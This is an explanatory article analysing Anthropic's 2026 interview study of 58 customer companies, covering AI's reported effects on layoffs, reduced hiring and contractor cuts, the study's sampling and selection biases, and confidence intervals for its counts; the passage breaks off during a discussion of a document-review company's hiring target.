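# Anthropic's 2026 study of AI, hiring and layoffs at 58 companies

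## What is the Anthropic report, and why was it written?

Anthropic's *Working with AI* is an interview study of 58 US companies that use Claude, the AI system Anthropic develops and sells. Nathan Wilmers, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic's economics team published it on 23 November 2026. Interviewees described few layoffs, but about two-thirds of the companies said AI had led them to hire fewer people than they otherwise would have. Interviewees also said that most uses of AI added value by raising output rather than cutting costs, and that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising jobs and workplaces around AI.

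Anthropic's own leaders differ publicly on how AI affects jobs. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has warned since 2025 that AI could eliminate a large part of entry-level office work. McCrory, who heads the company's economic research, argued in July 2026 that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment. The study's result, a fall in hiring without a wave of layoffs, fits parts of both positions, so its interpretation depends heavily on what the companies reported and how the researchers collected that information.

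### The company and the authors

Anthropic sells AI to other businesses. Claims Journal (2025), an insurance trade publication, listed software development, research and writing among the tasks that Anthropic's tools help speed up. Businesses can also build Claude into their own software through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. In September 2025 Anthropic analysed its API traffic and found that 77% of companies' use followed patterns of automation, often with the customer delegating a whole task to Claude instead of working through it step by step. In the same analysis, Anthropic noted the risk of worker displacement.

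All 58 companies that Anthropic questioned for the November study were its customers. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026), writing about earlier Anthropic research, cautions that the company has an interest in presenting its technology as revolutionary because that draws users and investors. The same caution applies to the November study.

The three authors had already studied jobs and AI. Massenkoff and McCrory devised "observed exposure", a measure of how much of an occupation's work people already do with Claude. In October 2026, the three turned to their own employer, with Regina Catipon. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that junior posts made up a smaller share than before of the technical positions the company was hiring for. Over the same period, the use of AI agents, which carry out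 multi-step tasks with little human direction, grew fast. By August, agents were doing six hours of interactive work for every hour an employee worked.

Anthropic's staff also produced more per person in code, sales and contracts processed. Human attention then became the limit. Even employees outside the technical teams would have needed half the working week to read everything their agents wrote.

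Wilmers and colleagues suggested that Anthropic could be a leading indicator for the wider economy. It may be, but Anthropic is an odd firm to generalise from because it builds AI tools and has reorganised its own work around them. *Working with AI* covers firms more like a law firm or a trucking company, which have neither advantage.

### The interviews

The researchers kept participants anonymous and held 66 face-to-face interviews at the 58 companies over a few months in 2026. At least 50 companies must therefore have contributed only one interview, so the study relies on one person's account for most of the firms.

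*AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (Faisal, 2026) lists manufacturers, technology companies, hedge funds, law firms, trucking companies and publishers among the 58 companies, which ranged from start-ups built around AI to century-old firms. The authors chose them for variety and did not try to make the sample representative, so "two-thirds of the companies" refers only to these 58 firms and is not an estimate for American employers in general. Many of the firms also used AI tools from other developers, so their answers about the effects of AI were not always about Claude.

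The interviewees included senior executives, department heads and ordinary staff, according to 自由時報's *AI系統做得出來卻推不動，Anthropic 訪58家企業揭自動化卡關原因* (2026), an article in the Taiwanese newspaper known in English as the Liberty Times. AI Founders' *Anthropic Asked 58 Customers Where AI Paid Off* (2026) quotes an operations director in hotel services, who said individual employees get so little out of the tools because they have no authority to change how the work is done. 虎嗅网's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), an account on the Chinese business site Huxiu, includes the head of engineering at a health-management company and an employee of a building-materials firm who was grateful for a string of small automations. This mix matters for the hiring result because a head of engineering probably knows how many people the department meant to recruit, whereas a junior employee can describe changes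 in the work but may never have seen a hiring plan.

Wilmers, Massenkoff and McCrory framed the study around three questions: how businesses across the economy are adopting AI, what bottlenecks they have met, and how employers can reorganise human expertise around more capable models. None of these questions is specifically about layoffs, and they discuss jobs as part of a broader study of adoption. They divided adoption into automation that management imposes, experiments that employees start, and attempts to reorganise a workplace around AI.

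The authors drew nearly 300 use cases from the conversations. Each is one application of AI at one company, so two firms that both draft contracts with AI count as two use cases. The authors sorted them by the benefit the interviewee described: more or better output for the company, lower costs, or a gain for employees, such as less tedious work. 虎嗅网 explained that the percentages cover only the use cases for which an interviewee said whether a benefit had arisen and where.

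The authors also ranked use cases by the value interviewees reported and by how much the organisation had changed to accommodate them. They counted mentions of each obstacle, and having too much AI output to review came first with 49. AI Founders took that figure from the technology site The Decoder's reading of Anthropic's chart.

The report relies on interviews. 自由時報 pointed out that its assessments of AI's benefits came mainly from interviewees' own descriptions, with no controlled experiment or other quantitative test. Interviews can show how something happens inside a firm, including things nobody thought to put in a questionnaire. They are much less useful for establishing how often it happens elsewhere or whether AI caused it.

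### Layoffs, attrition and reduced hiring

A layoff occurs when an employer ends a job because it no longer wants the position filled, regardless of the employee's merits. A few companies in the study parted ways with employees who refused to use AI. Those departures clearly involved AI, but they are not layoffs by this definition because the reason was the employees' conduct.

Attrition is the loss of staff who resign or retire, and backfilling is hiring someone to replace a worker who has left. Headcount is the number of people a company employs directly. It excludes contractors, which are people or outside firms, often in other countries, that a company pays for work without employing them. A company can end a contract with an offshore call centre without changing its headcount or laying anyone off.

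Suppose an insurance office has 40 claims handlers. In an ordinary year, six resign or retire and the office replaces them all. Then it starts using AI to summarise files and draft letters, and the manager fills only two of the six vacancies, leaving 36 handlers at the end of the year. The office has laid nobody off, so it pays no severance and makes no announcement, and the four other people it would have hired don't know that they missed out on a job.

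Reduced hiring is broader than this, because it can also happen in a company that is growing. Suppose the same office takes on a quarter more business and would once have needed ten extra handlers. With AI, it replaces all six leavers and adds only three people. Headcount rises from 40 to 43, but the office has hired seven fewer people than it would have without AI. Most of the reported reductions in the study were of this kind. *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (Neely, 2026) attributes about a third of the reductions to posts left empty after resignations, and most of the rest to companies that expected to grow without the extra staff they would otherwise have needed.

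Of the two routes, unfilled vacancies are easier to detect, at least in principle, because a company's records show that someone left and no one replaced them. Detecting growth without extra staff requires an estimate of what the company would have done without AI, and that estimate exists mainly in a manager's head. The manager may get it wrong, or may credit AI with a decision that had as much to do with interest rates or weak sales.

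In research on AI and jobs, AI exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do, or that people already use it for, and each study measures it differently. Anthropic compared its own usage data with a theoretical measure by the researcher Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, under which large language models could do 94% of tasks in computing and mathematical occupations and 90% in office and administrative ones. Massenkoff and McCrory's measure, observed exposure, starts from what people do with Claude at work. To calculate exposure for broad groups of occupations, Anthropic averages over the tasks in each occupation, weighted by the time they take, and then over the occupations in each group, weighted by how many people they employ.

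Anthropic also compared observed exposure with what respondents said about their own jobs. Those in the most exposed quarter mentioned a threat from AI three times as often as those in the least exposed quarter. But an exposed occupation is not necessarily shrinking. The measure records where AI is in use, and an employer may respond by asking for more work, hiring fewer people or changing nothing.

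### The dispute between Amodei and McCrory

In May 2025 Amodei told Axios that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. He urged companies and policymakers to stop "sugarcoating" the risk. In *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath*, Fortune's business editor, Lichtenberg (2026), traced the statements that followed, which do not form a single forecast.

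In a January 2026 essay, "The Adolescence of Technology", Amodei called AI a "general labor substitute for humans" that would displace the least skilled workers first and might create a lasting underclass of unemployed or very badly paid workers. By May he sounded more hopeful. He argued that if AI automates 90% of a job, the remaining 10% expands to fill people's time and makes them perhaps ten times as productive. He cited the Jevons paradox, the observation that total use of a resource may rise when it becomes more efficient to use. In June he moved back towards his earlier warning, saying that significant and enduring job loss might be intrinsic to the technology and that governments should respond with measures such as wage insurance and a universal basic income.

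McCrory set out his view in a long essay on the social network X in July 2026, drawing on 18 months of Anthropic's economic research. Unemployment in June was 4.2%, a level the Federal Reserve associates with full employment. There were about as many job openings as unemployed people, and employment among people of prime working age was near its highest level in decades. If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, unemployment should have risen among people whose jobs contain many tasks that Claude automates, relative to people in less exposed jobs. McCrory found no such difference in data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. He also did not expect AI to make unemployment noticeably higher a year later.

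McCrory's explanation was that AI's abilities are uneven. In the Labor Department's catalogue of occupations, he found no job whose tasks Claude handles in full, and complex work still needs people to direct the system and catch its errors. He had made a similar argument to Axios in January, saying that Claude tends to struggle most with the most complex tasks people give it, which makes human oversight more valuable. But he conceded that if AI begins to automate innovation itself, standard economic models allow for something like the upheaval that Amodei fears.

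Lichtenberg concluded that the data undermine the size and timing of Amodei's original scenario, but the conclusion about timing seems too strong. Amodei's forecast of one to five years from May 2025 covers May 2026 to May 2030, and the June 2026 figures fall at the very start of that period. They count against the fastest version of the forecast but do not rule out the slower ones. McCrory's own prediction extends only to July 2027.

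Comparing unemployment across occupations also leaves out graduates who have never had a job, because US statistics classify unemployed people by the last job they held. Amodei and McCrory come closest to agreeing about these workers. McCrory acknowledged in the July essay that hiring of young people into highly exposed roles had weakened over the previous year, and Anthropic had already reported tentative signs of slower hiring among recent graduates. Amodei sees the weakness in entry-level hiring as an early sign of something much worse, while McCrory sees it as an adjustment within a healthy labour market.

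McCrory has since published two more studies, one on Anthropic's own staff in October and *Working with AI* in November. Both deal with hiring more directly than the July essay did. Faisal read the November findings as less dramatic than Amodei's warning, which is true of the findings on layoffs. But Amodei's forecast was about entry-level jobs as well as unemployment, and a company can cut entry-level jobs without laying anyone off by not advertising them.

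## What did the companies say about layoffs, hiring and contractors?

Two of the 58 companies described someone losing a job because AI had automated the work. About two-thirds, or roughly 39, said they were hiring less because of AI. Anthropic summed up the result as "few layoffs but reduced hiring", although "reduced hiring" covers several quite different decisions.

Huxiu's Chinese account, *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录* (2026), also mentions five companies that dismissed employees who refused to use AI and nine that cut contractors. Neely also reports ten companies that hired more people because of AI. Each figure in the table is a number of companies out of 58, and a company may appear in more than one row.

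| What interviewees described | Companies | Share of the 58 |
|---|---|---|
| Layoffs because AI had automated the work | 2 | 3% |
| Dismissals of employees who refused to use AI | 5 | 9% |
| Less hiring because of AI | about 39 | about two-thirds |
| More hiring because of AI | 10 | 17% |
| Cuts to contractors | 9 | 16% |

### Layoffs and dismissals

At both companies with layoffs, management automated the work and then eliminated the job. It is unclear how many people this affected, because Neely writes of "someone" losing a job, which could mean one person at each company or a whole team.

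The number of companies with layoffs may also be higher than two. Most firms contributed a single interview, and the interviewee may not have known about a layoff in another department or may have preferred not to mention it. This is less likely at a start-up of a dozen people than at a century-old manufacturer with several sites.

"Few layoffs" refers to employees in the United States. Faisal says the finding is about domestic layoffs, and Huxiu says more narrowly that large-scale direct layoffs within the country were very rare. Neither description covers job losses among a company's employees abroad or its suppliers' staff.

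In practice, these layoffs can be hard to distinguish from the five companies' dismissals of employees for resisting AI. To hand an expert's work to an AI system, a company often needs the same expert to write the prompts, design the workflow and judge the output. One interviewee told the researchers that cooperating with such a project would be like building their own coffin. Huxiu does not link this remark to any of the dismissals, but it shows why an employee might refuse. If a company dismisses someone for refusing to help automate their own post, it records the reason as conduct, even if it would have abolished the post a year later.

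If all five are counted as layoffs, and no company appears in both groups, then employees lost jobs in connection with AI at seven of the 58 companies (12%). More than five times as many companies reduced hiring, so the contrast holds however the dismissals are classified.

### Two ways of hiring less

Neely attributes most of the reductions to companies growing without adding staff and about a third to jobs left unfilled after resignations. Neely does not define "reduction", which could mean a company that hired less, a separate decision within a company, or a single job.

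"About a third" probably means about a third of the companies that hired less. A third of the jobs is the least likely meaning, because the researchers would have needed every company to estimate how many people it had not hired, and the published estimates of that kind come from only a handful of firms. Huxiu also describes the split in terms of companies, reporting that some stopped replacing people who left, while a larger number found that they could expand without adding staff as they used to.

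On that reading, about 13 of the 58 companies left posts empty after resignations, and between 20 and 26 grew without their usual hiring. The first figure is more reliable because the second rests on managers' estimates.

Most of the companies that said they were hiring less were growing, so they may not have lost any staff. When a company leaves posts empty, the team shrinks, and the remaining staff must either take on the work or pass it to an AI system.

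The head of engineering at a health-management company said it did not need to hire as many people because it had bought a lot of extra capacity in the form of tokens. Tokens are the small pieces of text that AI models read and write, and AI developers usually charge businesses by the number they use.

Some of the reported reductions may be plans that the companies had not yet carried out. Neely writes that one company cut its planned hiring of document reviewers by more than 90%, but Huxiu presents the same figure as a target for the following year, which management struggled to get its reviewers to support. Another company decided that it could do without junior analysts. Both decisions concern future hiring, and companies can reverse them if work piles up, so they are weaker evidence of lost jobs than a post that has already been empty for a year.

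### The start-ups

The largest estimates came from start-ups built around AI. Six of them estimated how many employees they would need to run the same business without it, and the average was four times as many as they had. By that estimate, a start-up with 20 employees would need 80 without AI, so AI would be doing the work of 60 people, or three-quarters of the work.

The average of four comes from only six estimates, so one high estimate could raise it a lot. It would also be four if five start-ups had said "twice as many" and one had said "fourteen times as many". The average also leaves out start-ups that gave no estimate, and a founder who thinks AI has transformed the company is probably more likely to give one than a founder who has noticed little difference.

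The founders' fourfold estimate measures how much labour the present business would take without AI, not how many people the company would actually have employed. The 60 people in this example should therefore also not be counted as 60 lost jobs. A start-up that needed 80 salaries to launch its product might never have found investors, in which case AI made the company and its 20 jobs possible. Or it might have launched a much simpler product with the 20 people it could afford, in which case AI had no effect on headcount and gave customers a better product.

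The chief operating officer of one AI-based start-up had gone further than most, spending 90% of the operating budget on tokens and 10% on people. The officer believed AI could automate almost all back-office work, such as administration and record-keeping, and saw no need to recruit for it.

This is the most extreme example of a company choosing AI over staff, but the percentages describe only spending. A company can reach a 90/10 split by spending heavily on tokens as well as by employing very few people. With an annual budget of $1 million, it would spend $900,000 on tokens and have $100,000 left for staff, enough for perhaps one experienced employee. The tokens would not necessarily do the work of nine such employees. They might do the work of thirty, or of only three. Since the officer's reasoning was about back-office work, the split may also not reflect what the start-up spends on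 engineers or salespeople.

### The companies that hired more

Ten companies, about one in six, said that AI had led them to hire more people. Neely says they hired mainly to roll out the tools. Huxiu reports that, as part of rolling out AI, several companies in the study built shared stores of business data and secure places to run software, so that sales or operations staff could look up figures or make small tools with AI. Huxiu does not say that the ten companies hired people for these projects, but a company without enough technical staff might need to.

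It is hard to know how long such jobs will last. A company needs many people to connect its old systems to an AI model and fewer once the connection works. But somebody also has to maintain the software, including every new tool that a salesperson builds. The ten companies are evidence that AI creates some jobs inside the firms that adopt it, though the published accounts don't include a figure for how many.

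A company can hire more people for some jobs and fewer for others. A law firm might recruit two engineers to install an AI system and take on four fewer paralegals. If its interviewee mentioned both, the firm could be among both the ten and the 39. If no company was in both groups, 49 reported some effect of AI on hiring and nine reported none. If all ten were also among the 39, then 19 reported none. Roughly a sixth to a third of the companies therefore reported no effect of AI on hiring.

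### Contractors

Nine companies cut contracts for outside work, much of it offshore, including software development, customer service and legal services. More than four times as many companies cut contractors as laid off their own staff because of automation. Some of the 58 may have had no contractors to cut, so the share that made cuts may be higher among companies that used them.

One financial firm cut more than 100 offshore contractors in data and software development. This is the largest loss of work for which either Neely or Huxiu gives a figure, since neither says how many people were laid off at the two companies that automated jobs. The contractor cuts don't count as layoffs, so the firm could truthfully report that AI had led to none.

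An executive at another company said they had stopped using a design firm abroad because AI now did the work faster, better and more cheaply. The executive was directly comparing AI with the firm it replaced, which is stronger evidence than a manager's guess about how many people the company might have hired. But this is only the executive's account, and the designers may have judged the quality differently.

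When an outsourcing company loses an American client, it may dismiss its programmers or move them to another client, and the American client may never find out which. Anthropic's researchers therefore could not have learned from interviews with the customers whether the contractors lost their jobs. According to Faisal, they did flag the cuts as a possible early warning for the international business services industry, which does work such as programming and customer support for companies in other countries. That caution seems right, because nine companies are too few to establish a trend. If many American firms made the same choice, though, the job losses would appear first in the countries where the contractors live and would be largely absent from US employment figures.

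The counts do not establish Faisal's and Huxiu's claim that contractors are feeling the effects first. The researchers spoke to the companies over only a few months, and far more companies reported reduced hiring than cuts to contractors. Employers may well find it easier to end a contract than to dismiss an employee, but showing that contractors go first would require knowing when each company made each decision.

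Huxiu discusses the contractor cuts as part of the fall in hiring. If the researchers did the same, the two-thirds of companies counted as reducing hiring could include some that dropped an offshore supplier but kept recruiting employees as usual. At most nine companies could have been counted for that reason alone. Without those nine, about 30 companies would have reduced hiring of their own employees, rather than about 39, which is still just over half of the 58.

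### From companies to jobs

These figures are counts of companies, so a start-up with 12 employees has the same weight as a manufacturer with 12,000. Adding them up would not show how many jobs AI removed or created, even at the 58 companies.

AI could increase total hiring even if most companies hired fewer people because of it. If each of the 39 companies that hired less took on three fewer people than it would have without AI, and each of the ten that hired more took on 15 extra, there would be 117 fewer hires and 150 additional ones, a net gain of 33 jobs. But if one of the 39 were a large employer that left 500 posts unfilled, there would be a net loss of several hundred jobs. The first case is probably less realistic, since a company rarely needs 15 people to install software, but the published counts are compatible with both.

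Even a complete list of the jobs these companies never created would not be enough to work out AI's effect on employment. Someone who would have joined one of the 58 companies may have found similar work elsewhere, perhaps at a company that uses little AI, or may have taken a worse job or none. A company that grows without hiring may also win customers from a competitor, which then lays people off. Those layoffs would be partly due to AI, but a manager at the competitor might blame weak sales, and the growing company would report no layoffs.

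## How far can the answers of Anthropic's own customers be trusted?

Every company in the study is a customer of Anthropic, and Anthropic's economists asked the questions. Neely, who advises companies and boards, calls the result "a signal rather than a census". The likely errors would not all bias the results in the same direction. The layoff count is the more fragile of the two main results, because two or three missing companies could double it.

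### Which companies took part

Selection bias arises when the cases in a study differ systematically from those outside it. The most obvious difference here is that all 58 companies use AI. A business that doesn't use AI can hardly hire fewer people because of its own AI use, so the share of companies hiring less for this reason is almost certainly lower among American businesses in general. If a quarter of all businesses used AI, for example, and two-thirds of those hired less because of it, the share among all businesses would be about 17%. The layoff figure would fall from 3% to just under 1%. Studying only AI users therefore overstates both figures for the whole economy, but the ratio between them stays about the same.

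Even the 17% figure depends on the assumption that AI users in general resemble companies that buy Claude. A firm where two people occasionally use a free chatbot is also an AI user, but it probably hasn't changed its hiring plan because of AI.

By Faisal's account, the authors offer the study only as a qualitative snapshot, and they chose companies for variety, which gives unusual firms more weight than they have in the economy. Start-ups built around AI, the obvious example, plan from the beginning to employ few people, which raises the share of companies hiring less. They also have few long-established office jobs to abolish, which lowers the share making layoffs. Their effect may still be modest. If all six start-ups that estimated their staffing were among the roughly 39 companies hiring less, leaving them out would give about 33 of 52 companies, or 63%. The sample may have included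 other start-ups that gave no estimate, so the effect could be somewhat larger.

Companies also had to agree to talk. Satisfied customers are probably more willing than disappointed ones to give a supplier an hour, and they have probably found more work for AI to do, which would raise the hiring figure. The sample excludes businesses that tried Claude, gave up on it and went back to recruiting as before.

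Some interviewees, however, criticized Claude or the way people used AI, so they were not just being polite to a supplier. Huxiu quotes a chief technology officer who told the researchers that Claude was a terrible product manager, and an executive who thought a mediocre engineer with AI was a public menace. At some companies, heavy users annoyed their colleagues by sending them pages of AI-written text, which was known as throwing a "Claude grenade".

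A company that has recently laid people off because of AI has more reason to refuse an interview, since it may fear bad publicity or a dispute with former staff. If 100 of 1,000 Claude customers had made such layoffs, and 2% of them agreed to an interview compared with 6% of the other 900, the researchers would meet two companies with layoffs and 54 without. They would find a layoff rate of just under 4% when the true rate was 10%. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether refusals followed this pattern, but a fairly ordinary difference in willingness would hide most of the layoffs.

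The study has no answers from the people who lost their jobs. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, a collection of interviews with individual Claude users, quotes an American technical support specialist whose employer laid them off in May to replace them with an AI system. Interviews with a company's current staff would miss this person, and the employer might describe the same event as a reorganisation. Former employees can also be wrong, since they may blame AI for losing a job that weak sales would have ended anyway. Including them would probably still raise the layoff count.

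Finding the people whom companies never hired would help much less, because usually only the company knows why it hired fewer people. An applicant who gets no reply doesn't know whether the company filled the post, dropped it or gave the work to an AI system.

### What managers know and what they admit

To judge how many people a company would have hired without AI, a manager needs to know how much work AI is doing, and some managers in the study clearly did not know. One executive found that employees would not say how much time AI saved them, because they wanted to spend the ten hours a week they gained walking the dog. A private equity manager suspected that some staff at the fund's portfolio companies were in effect working half days. When employees hide the time they save, a manager may see only that the team is coping and never think of AI as the reason for not recruiting, which would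 make the reported figure too low.

Managers can also overestimate what AI has done for them. The company that planned to cut its hiring of document reviewers by more than 90% had counted on each reviewer working twice as fast. According to Huxiu, some reviewers finished a document in two minutes with the new tool, while others still took more than ten. If the interview had taken place before management noticed the difference, the company would have reported a large hiring cut that it might later have to reverse.

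Whoever approved the spending on Claude also has a reason to believe the money was well spent, and a smaller hiring plan is an easy saving to point to. These errors would be hard to measure, but overestimates seem more likely to dominate, because employees who try to hide savings from a manager don't always succeed, while almost everyone who makes a purchase wants to justify it.

Layoffs also raise a problem of candour. Neely points out that a hiring freeze is politically easier than redundancies because it requires no announcement or consultation and nobody pushes back. For the same reason, managers might be less willing to tell an interviewer about layoffs than about a freeze. Anthropic promised anonymity, which protects a company from the public, but the manager was still talking to an employee of a supplier.

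Some of the other answers suggest that embarrassment did not strongly influence what interviewees said. Interviewees at five companies described dismissing people who refused to use AI, which is hardly more flattering than a layoff, and an executive spoke bluntly about firing a foreign design firm. Managers willing to say such things would probably also have mentioned a layoff. Embarrassment may have hidden a few cases, but the refusal of whole companies to take part is a more plausible source of error.

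### What a sample of 58 can show

Suppose that none of these problems existed and that the 58 companies were a random sample. Chance alone would still leave a good deal of uncertainty. If the true share of companies with AI layoffs is p, the probability that exactly k of 58 random companies report one is

C(58, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(58 − k),

where C(58, k) is the number of ways to pick k companies out of 58.

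If the true share were 12%, one would expect about seven of the 58 companies to report layoffs. The formula gives a probability of 0.06% for none, 0.48% for one and 1.85% for two, so two or fewer would report layoffs only about 2.4% of the time. If the true share were 0.4%, two or more would report layoffs about 2.3% of the time. Statisticians commonly rule out any true share that would produce a count this low, or one this high, less than 2.5% of the time. The remaining shares form a 95% confidence interval, which for two companies out of 58 runs from about 0.4% to 12%.

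The table gives intervals for the other results, calculated the same way. Published accounts give the largest result only as "two-thirds", so its interval is based on 39 of the 58 companies, the nearest whole number. A count of 38 or 40 would move each end of that interval by about two percentage points.

| What interviewees described | Companies out of 58 | Range of true shares consistent with the count |
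|---|---|---|
| Layoffs because AI had automated the work | 2 | 0.4% to 12% |
| Dismissals of employees who refused to use AI | 5 | 3% to 19% |
| Cuts to contractors | 9 | 7% to 27% |
| More hiring because of AI | 10 | 9% to 29% |
| Less hiring because of AI | about 39 | 54% to 79% |

The upper limit for layoffs is 30 times the lower one. AI layoffs would be very rare at the lower limit, but at the upper limit about one company in eight would have made them. "Few layoffs" is therefore a fair description of the sample, but it may not hold for other companies.

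The difference between layoffs and reduced hiring is much more certain than the difference between layoffs and contractor cuts. Even the highest plausible share of companies with layoffs is far below the lowest plausible share with reduced hiring. If no company made both layoffs and contractor cuts, 11 companies made one or the other, and 11 tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as nine to two about 7% of the time.

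These intervals cover only random sampling error, not selection bias, which interviewing more companies in the same way would not reduce. But selection bias would have to be severe to produce the hiring result by itself. For the true share of Claude customers hiring less to be one in three, such companies would have had to be about four times as likely as the rest to end up in the study, which is conceivable if Anthropic mostly reached its keenest customers. For the true share to be as low as 12%, they would have had to be about 15 times as likely, which is very hard to believe.

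### The answers of 81,000 Claude users

Anthropic has also asked individuals about AI, and their account of who gains from it was noticeably different. For one week in December 2025, the company invited Claude users to talk to an AI interviewer about their hopes and fears, and 80,508 people in 159 countries did so. In Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), Massenkoff and Saffron Huang used Claude to sort the answers by occupation, career stage and other characteristics.

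About a quarter of the respondents, some 20,000 people, indicated who benefited from the time and effort AI saved. Most named themselves, mentioning faster tasks, a wider range of work and free time. Only 10% said employers or clients were asking for more work and getting it. In the company interviews, by contrast, just 7% of the use cases with a clear benefit helped employees directly.

Both results can be true. The 81,000 people were using personal accounts, often for projects of their own choosing, while a company buys AI for its own purposes. Many of the managers in the survey were entrepreneurs using Claude to build a business, so what benefited the firm also benefited them. The studies also counted different things, people in one and applications of AI in the other. And a salesperson who finishes a report in half the time may call the saving a personal gain, while the head of sales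 calls it a gain for the company.

Among survey respondents who named a beneficiary, 80% of senior professionals said they personally gained from AI, against 60% of those early in their careers. Early-career respondents were also much more likely to worry about losing their jobs. In the company study, senior executives and department heads spoke for many of the firms. They probably have the best experience of AI, so their account of its effects on junior staff may be too positive.

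The survey can't correct the company interviews, because it has similar faults. Massenkoff and Huang warn that people who use Claude privately and choose to answer questions about it may be especially inclined to see the benefits as their own. The interviewer did not ask directly about many of the things they measured, so Claude had to infer them from passing remarks and may have got some wrong. With 20,000 people, chance would shift a percentage by less than one point. The bias from hearing only from willing Claude users could be many times larger, and recruiting more volunteers would not remove it.

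### Anthropic's commercial interest

According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026), the Guardian reported in October that Anthropic could list its shares as soon as November, the month *Working with AI* appeared. Researchers quoted by the newspaper questioned the motives behind the October study of Anthropic's own staff. The same doubt applies to *Working with AI*, because a company seeking investors benefits from research that makes its product look valuable.

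Anthropic has a commercial interest in the findings whether or not it lists its shares. Its website files the report under labour-market research and productivity, but also under "Claude for Enterprise", the version of Claude it sells to large organisations. The findings suit a company selling such a product well, because they show customers producing more, saving on recruitment and rarely having to dismiss anyone. A finding of widespread layoffs might have alarmed politicians and made employees resist the software, while a finding of no effect on staffing would have given finance directors less reason to buy it. Commercial interest would therefore push the layoff figure down and the hiring figure up, the same direction as most of the selection problems.

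Anthropic's economists have a professional reason to get the answer right, because the company gives their team the task of producing reliable data for policymakers and the public. *Anthropic Chief Economist Says Company Is Exploring Ways to Steer AI* (The Harvard Crimson, 2026) reports that McCrory, speaking at a Harvard forum in September, described the team as trying to weigh harm to the public from Anthropic's decisions against its commercial interests. One of the team's projects is to find out whether the company can deliberately steer its technology towards helping workers instead of replacing them, and McCrory admitted to not knowing whether this was possible. The economists therefore also have a reason to hope that AI can make workers more valuable, and the finding that the best uses often involve reorganising jobs fits that hope.

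None of this is evidence that the researchers altered or withheld anything. They published the dismissals, the contractor cuts and the complaints about Claude, which a marketing department would probably have left out, though outsiders cannot easily check the rest. Anonymity may have made the interviewees more candid, but it also prevents other researchers from interviewing the same 58 companies.

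Individual cases can be true even in a biased sample, and some of these contain details that no statistics would reveal. Payroll records could show whether the document reviewers' employer hired fewer people the following year, but not that the software was ready before the staff were, or that managers had begun to consider giving the reviewers gift cards to get them to work faster.

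## What do the companies use AI for, and why do they still need their staff?

Most companies in the study used AI mainly to get more done, and much less often to save money. According to Huxiu, among the use cases for which interviewees said whether and where AI had brought a benefit, 55% gave the company more or better output, 19% lowered its costs, and 7% benefited employees directly. The other 19% had brought no benefit, or none yet established.

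A company that produces more with AI still needs people to decide what to make, check the results and deal with customers. That is probably one reason so few of the 58 companies laid anyone off, though it doesn't mean they will go on hiring as before.

### How the researchers counted benefits

Faisal reports that about half of the output gains came from speeding up or extending work the companies already did, and the other half from improving or creating products and services. The 7% for employees consists of 6% in which AI made the work less tedious or more satisfying and 1% in which people got more rest.

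The right-hand column of the table leaves out the use cases without an established benefit.

| Where the benefit arose | Share of use cases | Share of those with a benefit |
|---|---|---|
| More or better output | 55% | 68% |
| Lower costs | 19% | 23% |
| Gains for employees | 7% | 9% |
| None, or none established | 19% | n/a |

The same use of AI can fall into different categories, depending on what the firm did with the time saved and which effect the interviewee thought to mention. Suppose AI lets a paralegal draft a letter in half the time. If the firm sends out twice as many letters, its output rises. If it pays for fewer hours, its costs fall. If the paralegal goes home early, the employee benefits.

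AI can also increase output and reduce hiring at the same time, as when an insurance office uses it to handle more claims without adding staff. The large share of output gains is therefore consistent with the reports of reduced hiring and is not evidence that AI has no effect on jobs.

Each use case counts once, regardless of its value. A tool that saves a hedge fund $5 million a year would count the same as one that tidies up meeting notes.

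The 7% figure for employees is probably too low, because many of the interviewees were managers, and employees who gain free time have good reason not to tell their managers. Those who did mention it were often grateful. Employees at a food company thanked an executive because they could finally take a holiday in peace, and senior engineers at a consultancy were glad to spend less time checking technical standards.

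Some of the extra output may be work that nobody would have paid for before. In an August 2025 survey, 132 of Anthropic's own engineers and researchers estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not otherwise have been done (Anthropic, 2025). This included documentation, internal dashboards and small code fixes. Such work doesn't replace anyone's job, but it may also be worth less to the company than other work that takes as many hours, since the company had not thought it worth doing by hand.

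### Software that staff built with AI

A coding agent writes, runs and corrects programs from instructions in ordinary language, so people who can't program can now make software. A former airport operations manager built a program to track vehicles. Quality-control staff at a chemical plant, who had no programming experience, built one to monitor filtration rates. According to Huxiu, these beginners knew they were programming in Python only because Claude told them.

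The researchers could classify around 100 examples of such software by what it replaced. Faisal reports that about 80 of them automated tasks people had done by hand, such as updating spreadsheets, drafting meeting notes and chasing documents. The other 20 or so replaced existing software.

One of Anthropic's charts contains 140 pieces of software, which is probably consistent with the figure of 100. The chart covers all the AI-made software mentioned in the interviews, arranged by its author's role and its purpose. If an interviewee described a sales tool without explaining how people did the job before, the researchers could still include it in the chart.

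On that reading, about 40 pieces of software have no classification. If all 40 replaced older software, the share that automated manual work would fall from 80% to 57%, which is still a majority. If none did, it would rise to 86%.

Most of these tasks are only part of a job. Few companies employ someone just to update a spreadsheet. A program that does it may save an employee three hours a week, but the company would still need that employee for their other work.

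AI could easily translate the screens of one equipment manufacturer's product into ten languages, but the company dropped the feature because it had no support staff who could help customers in those languages. To benefit from the translation, it would have had to hire people or pay someone else to answer the calls.

### Automation ordered by management

Anthropic uses the term "top-down automation" for projects that management imposes. The document-review company is the clearest example of how such a project can stall. It had hoped to double each reviewer's output with a new AI tool and cut planned hiring by more than 90%.

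The hiring target depended heavily on the productivity target. Suppose the company has 100 reviewers, expects 20 to leave and expects the number of documents to grow by half. Without AI, it would need 150 reviewers and would have to hire 70. If each reviewer's output doubles, it needs only 75 and doesn't have to hire anyone, since 80 remain. If output rises by only a quarter, it needs 120 and must hire 40, which is 43% fewer than without AI. To cut hiring by 90%, it would need output per reviewer to rise by about 72%.

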